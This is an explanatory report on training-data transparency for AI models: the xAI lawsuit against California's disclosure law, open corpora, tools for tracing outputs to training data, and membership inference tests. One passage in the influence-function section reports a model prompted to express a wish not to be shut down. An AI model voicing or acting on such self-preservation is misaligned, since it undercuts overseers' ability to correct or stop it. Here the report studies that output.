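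Hattingh doubts that a high-level summary would reveal much. A developer can state that it filters its data without describing the filter, and general information is much harder to protect as a trade secret than a specific method. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic have already published summaries without apparent difficulty. If California accepts these, xAI would have to show why a similar summary would harm it more. xAI has a stronger argument about models released before the law existed, because it could not have known about the disclosure requirement when it developed them.

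xAI also argues that the law violates its freedom of speech by forcing it to publish information. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that the outcome may depend on which of three legal tests the courts apply:

| Test | What the state has to show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | The law rarely survives |
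| Intermediate scrutiny | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | The law can survive |
| *Zauderer* review | The disclosure is factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest, and not unduly burdensome | The law usually survives |

xAI wants strict scrutiny. California calls the summaries factual information about a product, which would justify a more lenient test. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief in support of greater transparency, in which the institute, a free-speech organisation, argues that such laws can break technology companies' monopoly on information about their systems.

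On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare products. He applied intermediate scrutiny and considered it too early to decide whether the law demands more than necessary. He warned that xAI might still win its free-speech claim.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the law remains in force. The ruling will decide only whether to suspend the law for now, but its reasoning could affect other transparency laws.

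California's defence depends partly on how little the law requires. General summaries are less likely to expose secrets, but they also tell users less, which helps xAI question what consumers would gain from them. Requiring a list of websites would make the summaries more useful but would also strengthen xAI's objections.

### Why disclosure may change little

Shen and colleagues divide the problems with disclosure laws into three gaps. One is the specification gap, a mismatch between a law's aims and the information it requires. For example, no current law gives people a right to membership queries, which could tell them whether a model was trained on their personal data or their book. A company could therefore fully comply with a disclosure law without answering the questions that motivated it.

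The enforcement gap is the lack of ways to make companies disclose information and to check it. California's AB 2013 has no enforcement clause, so the state would probably rely on its Unfair Competition Law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Individuals can sue only if they lost money because a company failed to disclose. EU fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and the AI Office can demand documents from providers.

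Disclosure can also be expensive for a company that has used data unlawfully. Anthropic settled a copyright lawsuit, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion, which is 600,000 times the maximum California penalty for one violation. Shen and colleagues argue that a developer may rationally choose to risk the penalty rather than disclose. This could also explain why the AI Accountability Lab found that none of the EU summaries mentioned the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training.

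Many supporters of AI transparency take food labels as their model, but food labelling rules can be weakly enforced. In 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration tested random samples and found that 48% of products gave the wrong amount of vitamins A and C. US regulators later abandoned such random testing. Food regulators could still buy a product and analyse it in a laboratory, but a regulator who buys access to a chatbot does not get its training data.

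The impact gap remains even when disclosures are accurate. Few consumers have the time or knowledge to interpret them, and those who do may have no alternative if every capable model was trained on most of the web. Companies can also comply without changing anything. After US law made sesame a declarable allergen, more products listed it, because producers risked little by declaring too much. Google's California statement is similarly broad. It covers services from advertising to Gemini, and in it Google says that datasets "may include" copyrighted material, which is true of nearly any collection of web pages.

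Shen and colleagues recommend designing disclosures for journalists, researchers and non-profits who can interpret them for the public. The AI Accountability Lab's grades are an example of such interpretation, though the lab can base them only on what companies publish.

*What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) makes a more fundamental objection, that even an accurate list of a dataset's contents gives little accountability. The list shows what a developer included but not why, so people who object have no reasoning to challenge. For example, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run web crawlers, but the public does not know how the crawlers find pages or which pages they collect first. Research on crawlers suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language institutional sites. Orr also notes that developers build datasets by trial and error, then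 document the process as if it had been orderly.

Knowing why a developer included particular data would help people contest its decisions, but an author who wants to know whether a book was used needs a list of the training data. Current summaries mostly provide neither the reasons nor the list.

Requiring developers to give reasons would also be harder to defend in court. The judgements that Orr wants companies to explain are largely what xAI claims as its trade secret. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to require facts instead of opinions, because courts have been more sceptical of laws that make companies state views on contested subjects. A developer's reason for excluding a website is arguably a fact about its conduct, but an assessment of whether the exclusion biased the model is closer to an opinion. Hattingh suggests confidential disclosure to regulators could meet part of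 the public's need. That would reduce the risk to trade secrets, but users would have to rely on the regulator's conclusions.

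## Searching open corpora and tracing outputs to them

An author who wants to know whether a fully open model was trained on her essay can search the training corpus herself instead of relying on the developer's summary. Counting a phrase in a trillion-token corpus now takes a fraction of a second. Researchers can also try to work out which documents led the model to a particular answer, but this is much harder, and the documents that influenced an answer are often not the ones that state it.

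### Which models are fully open

*What Carries Forward?* (2026) examined the documentation of 41 selected language model releases. For 14 of them, the developers gave substantial access to the training code and to either the data or the information needed to reproduce it. The other 27 were open-weight models whose developers gave limited access to anything else.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released the first OLMo models in February 2024 and new generations in November 2024 and November 2025, according to *Project Greenhouse* (2026). Several other releases followed in the autumn of 2026. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model from the chip company AMD that uses only part of its network for each token. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) extends the Swiss Apertus models to images and sound, and Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presents five small models for research.

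| Release | Parameters | Published besides the final weights |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, November 2025 | 7 and 32 billion | Data for every stage, code, training logs, checkpoints |
| Instella-MoE, September 2026 | 16 billion (2.8 billion active per token) | Data mixtures, code, checkpoints from every major stage |
| Apertus 1.5, October 2026 | 8 and 70 billion | List of downloadable datasets with versions and licences, post-training data, code, checkpoints |
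| Olmicro, November 2026 | 275 million to 2.7 billion | Data, code, 1,707 checkpoints |

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. The Apertus team also publishes the charter that guides its preference training. It applies opt-outs retroactively, dropping pages collected before a website disallowed crawlers.

*Project Greenhouse* does not count DR Tulu, a research agent, as fully open because only the later stages of its training are open. Its developers released its weights, code and agent-training data, but they started from an open-weight model whose pre-training data are not fully available.

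Fully open models still trail open-weight ones, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. In early 2025, The Decoder's *OLMo 2 32B sets a new standard for true open source LLMs* reported an estimate that open systems were about 18 months behind closed ones. But the 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus 1.5 follows instructions better than every model its developers compared it with, including open-weight ones.

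### Counting any phrase in a trillion tokens

Reading a whole corpus for every query would take far too long. The search engine that Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, describe avoids this by sorting the corpus in advance. A suffix is everything from a given position to the end of the text, and a suffix array lists the starting positions of all suffixes in alphabetical order. For the six words "to be or not to be", it looks like this:

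| Rank | Starts at word | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | be |
| 2 | 2 | be or not to be |
| 3 | 4 | not to be |
| 4 | 3 | or not to be |
| 5 | 5 | to be |
| 6 | 1 | to be or not to be |

Suffixes with the same beginning are always next to each other in the list. "To be" begins the suffixes at ranks 5 and 6, so it occurs twice. To find where a block of matching suffixes starts, the program looks at the middle of the list, checks whether the phrase belongs before or after that point, discards the other half, and repeats the process on what remains. With a trillion tokens, finding the start takes about 40 of these steps, and finding the end takes another 40. The distance between them is the count, and the positions in the block identify the documents that contain the phrase.

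The real index sorts tokens by number instead of words by letter. It uses seven bytes per token, two for the text and five for the position. For the 1.4 trillion tokens of RedPajama, the index was about 10 terabytes, and one large server built it in two days. Counting a phrase then took less than 20 milliseconds on average. Dividing two such counts gives how often a word follows a given context, which Izzo compared with the Pythia models' predictions.

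Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, compressed the index to 44% of the size of the text. They indexed 46 terabytes of web text, though a query of 1,000 characters could take up to 25 seconds. They used the index to check whether questions from common tests were already on the web. They cut each question into overlapping pieces of 50 characters and called it "dirty" if at least 80% of the pieces occurred in the corpus. The highest share of dirty questions they report is 40%, in SQuAD, a reading test.

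For reading tests, they searched for the passage, not the question. SQuAD takes its passages from Wikipedia, so a match doesn't necessarily mean the answers were there too. Developers also filter web text before training, so a question in a crawl may never reach a given model. A researcher has to search the model's own training corpus to find out whether it did.

### Matching an answer to its corpus

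Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool that does this for whole answers. It compares what an OLMo model writes with the model's complete training data, including post-training data. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, that means 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool works in five steps:

1. It finds every stretch of the answer that occurs word for word in the training data and that no longer match contains. A stretch may not begin or end in the middle of a word, or run past the end of a sentence.
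2. It multiplies together the corpus frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the smallest products, which are mostly long or contain rare words. From an answer of 450 tokens, it keeps 23.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and extracts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the conversation.

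The suffix array makes the first step fast. Suppose the answer contains "to be loved" and the corpus is the six words in the table above. The phrase doesn't occur there, but it would sort between ranks 5 and 6. The longest match must be at the start of one of these two entries, and both start with "to be". So one lookup for each position in the answer is enough. In tests on 98 conversations, finding the matches and retrieving the documents took about 4.5 seconds per answer.

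In one example, the tool highlighted the phrase "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair," in an OLMo model's answer and listed ten training documents that contain it. The match ends at the comma because no training document continues with the same words as the answer. Users can open a document, read the text around the phrase and usually find the address of the original web page, which helps them judge whether the source is reliable.

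The model might have written the same sentence without those ten documents. Other pages surely give the same date in different words, and the tool cannot find them. Liu and colleagues warn against reading the matches as causes of the output, or even as evidence for it.

Matches also arise without any copying. For the infini-gram study, Liu and colleagues searched the Pile for text from new human-written documents, after removing Pile documents that closely overlapped with them. At the median position in the new documents, the preceding six tokens still appeared in the same order somewhere in the Pile. The matches occurred mostly because people reuse phrases in English, and they do so even more in mathematics. One model wrote a line calculating that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten, and OLMoTrace found the same line in the post-training data. A model would write that line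 whether it had memorised it or learned to do the calculation.

The lack of a match doesn't prove that an output is independent of the corpus either. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. It did well on stretches of seven tokens, but on stretches longer than 15 it ranked the true source much lower than a competing method did, because each new name interrupts the exact match.

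### Estimating which documents mattered

To ask about causes is to ask what the model would have done without a document. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought to modern machine learning in 2017, estimate this without retraining the model. They start by asking how the trained weights would shift if one document z counted slightly more:

influence of z = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ is the weights, L(z, θ) is the training error on the document, and f is the output of interest, such as the log probability of an answer. The symbol ∇ means the list of slopes that describe how a quantity changes with each weight. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training error, which captures how firmly the rest of the corpus holds the weights in place. The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The document pushes the weights, H⁻¹ converts the push into the distance they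 would move, and ∇f converts that movement into a change in the answer. Deleting one of N documents should change f by about −influence/N.

A model with a single weight, θ, shows how the estimate works. The data are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and the error on each number is half its squared distance from θ. The best θ is the mean, 4, and H is 1. If f is θ itself, the influence of the number 10 is 6, so deleting it should lower θ by 6/5, to 2.8. The best θ without it is actually 2.5, the mean of the other four numbers. The estimate is rough because 10 is a fifth of the data, and it improves as each item's share shrinks.

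For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so nobody can compute it directly. Grosse and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, treated each layer separately and approximated its part of H with products of much smaller matrices. They also limited the search to promising candidate documents. Another shortcut is to compress each document's list of slopes into a far shorter one. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the error, which is normally not the case for large models.

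Grosse and colleagues applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. One of their prompts led the models to express a wish not to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts shared phrases with the answer but were otherwise irrelevant. For the largest model, they were about related themes, such as survival and artificial intelligence. Word order also mattered, since a text that mentioned two things in the opposite order to the prompt and answer had almost no influence.

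Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for LLM Pretraining*, searched a corpus of 160 billion tokens for the sources of an 8-billion-parameter model's factual answers. Keyword search was better than their influence method at finding passages that state the fact. But training the model for one extra step on the passages the influence method picked raised the probability of the answer more, even though many of those passages didn't state the fact. A text can influence an answer by giving the model more exposure to a name, or by teaching it what kind of answer usually follows such a question. The passages that influenced answers and the passages that stated the facts overlapped more as models grew and trained on more data.

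This makes attribution methods harder to test. *TRAK* (2023) describes a benchmark built from facts that a model can state only after further training on a set of abstracts. A method scores well if it retrieves the abstracts that express those facts. If other abstracts also helped the model, a method would lose points for correctly finding them.

Recent work has traced behaviour as well as facts. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* describes how researchers studied where Olmo's ability to reason about social situations came from and found that writing rich in dialogue and personal interaction had an outsized influence. Ai2 also reports that the company Goodfire traced unwanted behaviour to individual examples in Olmo's preference data and tested targeted fixes, while keeping the broader gains from that training.

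### Checking an attribution by retraining

The most direct way to check a tracing method is to remove the documents it identifies and train the model again. Suppose the method identifies 100 documents as the main causes of an answer. A researcher trains several models without those documents and several without 100 documents chosen at random. Each group needs several models because chance alone makes training runs differ. If the method is right, the answer should be less probable in the first group than in the second. A more thorough check is to train many models on random subsets of the corpus and measure how well the method predicts the differences between their answers.

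Repeated retraining is impractical for a large model. The larger Olmo 3 model took 47 days to train before post-training, so ten retrainings would take more than a year on the same machines. Pre-training the smallest Olmicro model takes about a day on a single server with eight processors, so a university group could retrain it 50 times. However, small models may draw on different documents from large ones, as the shutdown example suggests.

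Saved checkpoints let researchers test a document's influence without retraining a model from scratch. *SwaFlow* (2026) presents a family of experimental models trained on Olmo 3's pre-training corpus, with 386 saved training states and the exact order of the data. A researcher can load a state saved before the model saw a document, then resume training without that document to test its effect at that point in training.

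All of this depends on the published material being complete enough to train from. Engineers at Google tested this for Olmo 3 by training the 7-billion-parameter version from scratch with different software and processors (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026, *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*). Their model matched the original on text that neither model was trained on.

### Linking exposure to answers

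Open data also let researchers compare what a model was trained on with what it can answer. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this for OLMo 2 by searching its corpus for the names of people, places and concepts, then writing multiple-choice questions from documents that mention them. For comparison, they collected questions about events after the model's release. The table gives the share of correct answers, where guessing would score 25%.

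| Questions about | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names that occur often | 86.5% | 87.7% | 92.2% |
| Names that occur exactly once | 53.6% | 60.9% | 68.2% |
| Later events, from Wikipedia | 47.5% | 52.6% | 60.5% |
| Later events, from a news quiz | 24.6% | 32.0% | 41.8% |

Frequency matters, as it did in the studies of rare facts. But the largest model also answered 60.5% of the Wikipedia questions about events it could not have read about, perhaps because older knowledge rules out some of the options. A score of 68.2% on names that occur once therefore doesn't show that the model remembers the one document. For their main analysis, Ye and colleagues dropped every question about later events that any of the models had answered correctly at least once in open-ended form, which lowered the 60.5% to 43.8% and so widened the gap between seen and unseen material.

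Ye and colleagues also conclude that models store rare facts that they fail to output. They trained a simple classifier to recognise correct answers from the model's internal calculations. For the smallest model, the classifier assigned an average score of 84% to correct answers about names that occur once, although the model itself chose the right answer only 54% of the time. But on the full set of Wikipedia questions about later events, the classifier's score was 81%. The model cannot have stored those facts in training, so the classifier must be detecting something else, such as how plausible an answer sounds.

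The finding that the largest model judges its own answers well on familiar material has a similar problem. Its judgements were right 84% of the time on questions from academic texts in the corpus. But it answered 83% of those questions correctly, so approving every answer would have been right about as often. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adjust for this.

Counting names can miss texts that discuss something without using its full name. An article about the American football player Josh Allen may call his team "the Buffalo Bills", "Buffalo" or "the team", and use "Buffalo" for the city a few lines later. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, labelled such mentions throughout the English Wikipedia. They used the site's own links, a program that matches names to entries, and another that works out what pronouns and descriptions refer to. Searching by these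 labels worked better than searching by name for 66% to 80% of the entries. More than 97% of the passages found by label were relevant, compared with as few as 27% of those found by name.

They then trained 12 models, with up to 1 billion parameters, on the labelled text and recorded which passages each model processed at each step. The models learned facts better from passages that named the people or things involved than from passages that referred to them indirectly. Simple name counts are therefore somewhat less misleading, because some of the mentions they miss teach the model less. The models also learned and forgot common facts more often than rare ones during training, so the total number of mentions is not enough to tell whether a model still knows a fact at the end. The models were trained only on Wikipedia, and the best one correctly answered 7.4% of a standard set of factual questions,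 but 66% of questions whose subject and answer often appear together.

### What outsiders found in C4 and LAION-5B

C4 is a cleaned web corpus that Google made from an April 2019 crawl to train its T5 models. Dodge and colleagues (2021) audited it in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* and found problems that no summary had mentioned. The corpus's largest single source was a website of patents, some of them machine-translated, and it contained examples from tests used to evaluate models.

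They also examined what the cleaning had removed. Google's filter discarded any page containing a word from a list of "bad" words, most of them sexual. In a sample of the discarded pages, only about 31% were mainly sexual, and others dealt with subjects such as medicine and law. The filter removed about 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6% of those in White-aligned English. It was also more likely to remove pages that mentioned gay and lesbian people. The researchers advised developers to stop using such lists. In 2023, the *Washington Post* worked with Ai2 to rank the websites in C4 and let readers look up any site. It found a notorious source of pirated books among the 200 largest.

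LAION-5B, a dataset for training image generators, consists of about 5.8 billion links to images with their captions. For *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023), a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, searched the dataset for child sexual abuse material. He used its own safety scores to select suspicious entries, then used software to compare the images' digital fingerprints with databases of known abuse material. The search found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them.

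LAION, the non-profit behind the dataset, withdrew it that December. In August 2024 it published a new version without 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations. That month, the company Runway took down its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator trained on LAION data. Neither step removed the copies that people had already downloaded. Outsiders cannot run the same search on the private datasets used to train closed image generators, and the response to LAION's openness gives developers little reason to publish those datasets.

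## Statistical tests of whether a text was in the training data

The author who searched an open corpus for her essay cannot search the corpus of a closed model. She can only test the model for signs that it learned from the essay. Training reduces a model's error on the texts in its corpus, so a text that the model predicts unusually well may have been in that corpus. Researchers call tests based on this idea membership inference attacks, because they first used them to study how models leak private data. The tests have proved much weaker on large language models than early results suggested.

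### From probabilities to a verdict

A tester computes a score for the text from the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens. She then computes the same score for texts that the model cannot have been trained on, and picks a threshold that few of them pass. If ten out of 1,000 of these texts pass, the false positive rate is 1%. This is a hypothesis test, so if the text in question passes, she has a reason to reject the null hypothesis that the developer trained the model without it.

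*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) compared five scores for testing whether a text was in a model's training data. The simplest is the loss, L(x), which is the average of −ln p over the text's tokens, the same quantity that pre-training minimises. A low loss is weak evidence on its own that the text was in the training data, since models also predict simple or formulaic texts well without having been trained on them. The other four scores are designed to correct for this.

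| Score | How to compute it | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | L(x) minus the loss of a second model | The second model shows how hard the text is to predict |
| Zlib | L(x) divided by the size of the compressed text | Repetitive text compresses well and is easy to predict |
| Neighbourhood | L(x) minus the average loss on slightly altered copies | The copies are about as hard to predict as the original |
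| Min-K% | The average of −ln p over the K% least probable tokens | Any model can guess the easy tokens |

Suppose a model gives eight of a sentence's ten tokens a probability of 0.9 each, and the other two, a surname and a date, 0.01 each. If training on the sentence raises those two to 0.1, the loss falls from 1.01 to 0.54 and Min-20% falls from 4.6 to 2.3. The loss also depends on how predictable the other eight tokens are, which varies from sentence to sentence, whereas Min-20% excludes them.

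All five scores need the model's probabilities, which few closed services return. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (Yi and Li, 2026) uses only generated text. Its method samples the model's next word up to 100 times at each position in the text and measures how close in meaning the samples are to the word that actually comes next.

### Why a few false alarms matter

Researchers usually summarise a test by its AUC, or area under the curve. The curve plots the true positive rate (the share of members the test detects) against the false positive rate at every threshold. The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a stronger score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

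A test's high average accuracy is not enough to show that a particular text was in the training data. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that researchers should instead report the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. Most earlier tests did poorly by that measure.

Suppose a publisher tests 1,000 books, 100 of which were in the training data, with a test that detects 10% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. The test correctly flags about 10 of the 100 members and wrongly flags about 9 of the 900 non-members. An accusation is then little better than a coin toss, and 90 of the books that the developer used go unnoticed. The result depends heavily on how many of the books were members to begin with:

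| Members among the 1,000 books | Correct accusations | False accusations | Share of accusations that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 9.9 | 9% |
| 100 | 10 | 9 | 53% |
| 500 | 50 | 5 | 91% |

*On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2020) points out that most items were not in the training data, which makes false alarms a particularly serious problem for membership tests.

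### Early successes that came from dates and style

In 2023, Shi and colleagues introduced Min-K% and reported an AUC of 0.88 for GPT-3 on excerpts from copyrighted books. Nobody outside OpenAI had a list of GPT-3's training texts, so the researchers treated older books as members of the training set and books published after the model's training as non-members. They built a similar test set, WikiMIA, from older and newer Wikipedia articles, and many later studies used it.

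Duan and colleagues tested the five scores where they knew the right answers. They used the Pythia models, whose corpus, the Pile, comes with a test portion that its makers kept out of training. Members and non-members therefore came from the same sources and the same period. On models with up to 12 billion parameters, no score reached an AUC above 0.6, except on computer code from GitHub. The researchers then replaced the Wikipedia non-members with articles created from August 2023 onwards, more than three years after the members. This table shows the AUC for the largest model:

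| Score | Non-members from the same period | Newer non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.516 | 0.680 |
| Reference | 0.579 | 0.796 |
| Zlib | 0.524 | 0.607 |
| Neighbourhood | 0.520 | 0.626 |
| Min-K% | 0.517 | 0.719 |

Both columns use the same model and member texts. The scores improved because newer articles are harder for the model to predict, whether or not it memorised the older ones.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, showed that such results can be obtained without querying a language model. They trained a simple classifier to separate "members" from "non-members" by counting words. Its AUC was 0.99 on WikiMIA and 0.94 on the set of book excerpts, higher than the published tests had achieved on the models. On WikiMIA, the most informative words were years such as 2014 and 2023. In the books, formatting indicated the date, for instance whether a text had "didn't" or "did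 not".

Such differences are hard to remove. In an earlier study, Meeus and colleagues matched the original publication years of books from Project Gutenberg, an online library, so that members and non-members both dated from 1850 to 1910. The word counter still separated them almost perfectly, because the library had changed the standard text at the beginning and end of its files. After the researchers cut the first and last tenth of every book, the AUC was still 0.89. But on random samples from the Pile's training and test portions, the word counter did little better than chance, as did the older membership tests and five newer ones.

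Researchers had by then evaluated at least ten new tests on data split by date, and the practice continues. Yi and Li's benchmark for current commercial models takes its members from 2015 and 2016 and its non-members from 2025. They also use a version of Duan and colleagues' test set that leaves out non-members that share much of their wording with the training data. This filter also makes members and non-members differ. On the GitHub and PubMed parts of this version, Meeus and colleagues' word counter had AUCs of 0.86 and 0.78, while Yi and Li's test scored 0.84 and 0.68 on a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. Yi and Li's test may well detect some memorisation, but these results cannot show how much.

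Duan and colleagues give two reasons the tests do so badly on a fair comparison. Developers usually train on most of a huge corpus only about once, which leaves little trace of any one text. Members and non-members also share much of their wording. In the Pile's test portion, an average of 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in Wikipedia articles also occur in the training portion, as do 76.9% of those in GitHub code.

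The scores are also sensitive to small changes in the text. Duan and colleagues took texts from Pythia's training data and replaced one token in each with a random one. The reference test flagged fewer than 1% of these altered texts as training data, at a threshold where it wrongly flagged 10% of texts that were not in the training data. The random token made the altered texts less predictable than ordinary unseen text. Someone who tests a slightly different edition of a text may therefore get a negative result even though the model was trained on nearly all of it.

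### How well the strongest test works

The scores so far are cheap to compute. A more powerful method, the likelihood-ratio attack that Carlini and colleagues introduced, measures how much difference a particular text makes to a model. The tester trains many reference models, each on a random half of a large collection, so that about half of them see any given text. For each text x, she then compares the losses of the models that saw it with those of the models that did not. If s is the loss of the model under investigation, the test statistic is

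Λ(x) = p(s | trained with x) / p(s | trained without x)

Suppose the loss on an essay averages 2.9 for models trained on it and 3.0 for models that were not, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. If the losses are normally distributed and the model under investigation has a loss of 2.85, the likelihood ratio Λ is about 2.7, meaning that this loss is about 2.7 times as likely if the essay was in the training data. A tester who initially thought there was a 10% chance that the essay was in the training data would raise her estimate to only about 23%.

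Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran this test at a scale few others could afford. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on parts of C4, the cleaned web corpus. They wanted to know whether the tests that use less compute fail for lack of compute or because the models retain too little to detect.

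The tests, which each used 128 reference models, clearly beat guessing (an AUC of 0.5), but the AUC stayed below 0.7 for every model trained in the usual way, with one pass through an amount of data suited to its size. The highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters, and the AUC for the largest model was 0.553. Doubling the number of reference models to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%.

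The test was also unreliable for the texts it scored as most likely to be in the training data. Of the 1,000 highest-scoring texts for a 140-million-parameter model, 713 were members of the training data and 287 were not. Half of all the texts in that experiment were members. If only a tenth had been, about 22% of the texts above the same threshold would have been members. For many texts, the result also depended on the order of the training data, which a tester cannot know for a commercial model. The test could identify a member correctly, then miss it after the model was retrained with the data in a different order.

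Repetition makes detection easier. When the researchers trained a 44-million-parameter model with two passes over half the data instead of one pass over all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. Larger models were also easier to test than smaller ones trained on the same amount of data. Commercial models are far larger than any in this study, and their developers may deliberately repeat material they rate highly, as the Olmo team did. But these developers also use far more training text, which makes detection harder. The results therefore indicate how well a test would work for a text that a modest-sized model was trained on once, but they are a less certain guide to testing a commercial model for a famous book.

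### Pooling weak signals

*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) proposes testing a whole collection at once, so a publisher with thousands of articles does not need a reliable verdict on each one. The tester computes several membership scores for each document, combines them, and checks whether the suspect documents score differently on average from comparable documents that the model has not seen. In the paper's scenario, a trusted third party runs the test with access to the model's probabilities.

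Pooling many documents can reveal a signal too weak to detect in any one of them. Suppose training shifts a document's score by a tenth of a standard deviation. The AUC for classifying single documents is then 0.53, too close to chance (0.5) to be useful. But if the tester compares 2,000 suspect documents with 2,000 known non-members, the average scores should differ by about 3.2 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in that direction less than once in 1,000 tests.

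Pooling also magnifies any other difference between the two groups. If the publisher's articles are a tenth of a standard deviation easier to predict than the comparison set because of their subject or style, the test will give an equally significant false positive. It therefore needs a held-out set that closely matches the articles in both respects. Maini and colleagues' examples include an author comparing a published text with unpublished drafts, but few people have enough suitable drafts. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) adds that the original source of a collection may no longer be available, so nobody can draw more samples from it.

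Researchers have tried other ways to supply the missing comparison. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) uses a model to write held-out texts. Machine-written text may be easier or harder to predict than human writing, so the tester has to correct for that difference. Yang, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *Shift-Aware Score Transport for Privacy Auditing Without Retraining*, keep the imperfect non-members but adjust their scores. They learn how the scores depend on a text's characteristics and estimate what non-members resembling the training data would have scored. They then subtract a margin for error, based on how far off such estimates are for known non-members. They designed the method to measure privacy leaks, and it also requires texts that the tester knows were in the training data.

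Pooling weak signals has worked well for some models that make predictions from tables. Wahdany, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models*, combined hundreds of these signals into a fingerprint of each dataset. In one method, they copied rows of the dataset into the prompt with wrong answers, because a model that learned from the dataset may still predict the right ones. The AUC reached 0.99 for one model but varied between models. These models can train on the same dataset many times in different forms, so the result does not apply to an article that a language model trained on once.

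### Testing documents, collections and subsets

*A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) presents a single procedure for testing whether the developer used a particular document, whether a collection as a whole shows signs of use, and which documents in the collection are most likely to have been in the training data.

The procedure splits each document into chunks, because a model may have retained only a few passages of a long text. It combines several scores for each chunk, using weights learned from documents of known status. It then calculates the chunk's p-value, which is roughly the share of known non-member chunks with evidence at least as strong. The document's score is the average of cot(πp) over its chunks. This function is zero at p = 0.5 and grows rapidly as p approaches zero. A chunk with a p-value of 0.001 contributes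 318 to the sum being averaged, so one passage with strong evidence can outweigh many with little.

Next, the auditor compares the document with n held-out non-members:

p = (1 + number of held-out documents that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

With 99 held-out documents, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, for a document that scores higher than all of them. To test the whole collection, the procedure measures how far the collection's scores differ from those of the held-out documents, then repeats the measurement many times after randomly shuffling documents between the two groups. To pick out individual documents, it limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flagged documents that were not in the training data. At a limit of 10%, it can flag ten documents in a collection of 100 only if all ten have p-values of at most 0.01. *Membership Inference Attacks with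 False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) had earlier presented a method for adding such a limit to existing tests.

Niu and colleagues tested the framework on scientific papers from the Pile with a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. At a false positive rate of 1%, the framework detected 15.6% of members, compared with 3.8% for Min-K%. Averaging the evidence over chunks gave a slightly higher AUC but detected only 7.4%, so AUC alone can be misleading.

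Detecting that a collection had been used was much easier than identifying which of its documents were used. When half the papers in a collection were in the training data, the collection test flagged about 75% of collections of 30 papers and all collections of 100. In the same collections, the procedure identified fewer than 10% of the papers that were in the training data. A scholarly publisher might therefore learn that a developer had probably used its journals, but not which articles.

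The method did best on data from later training. Niu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model twice on 89,732 medical questions and answers. In collections where half the records had been used in this training, the method found about 75% of the training records while keeping the false discovery rate below 10%. Niu and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure explains the better result.

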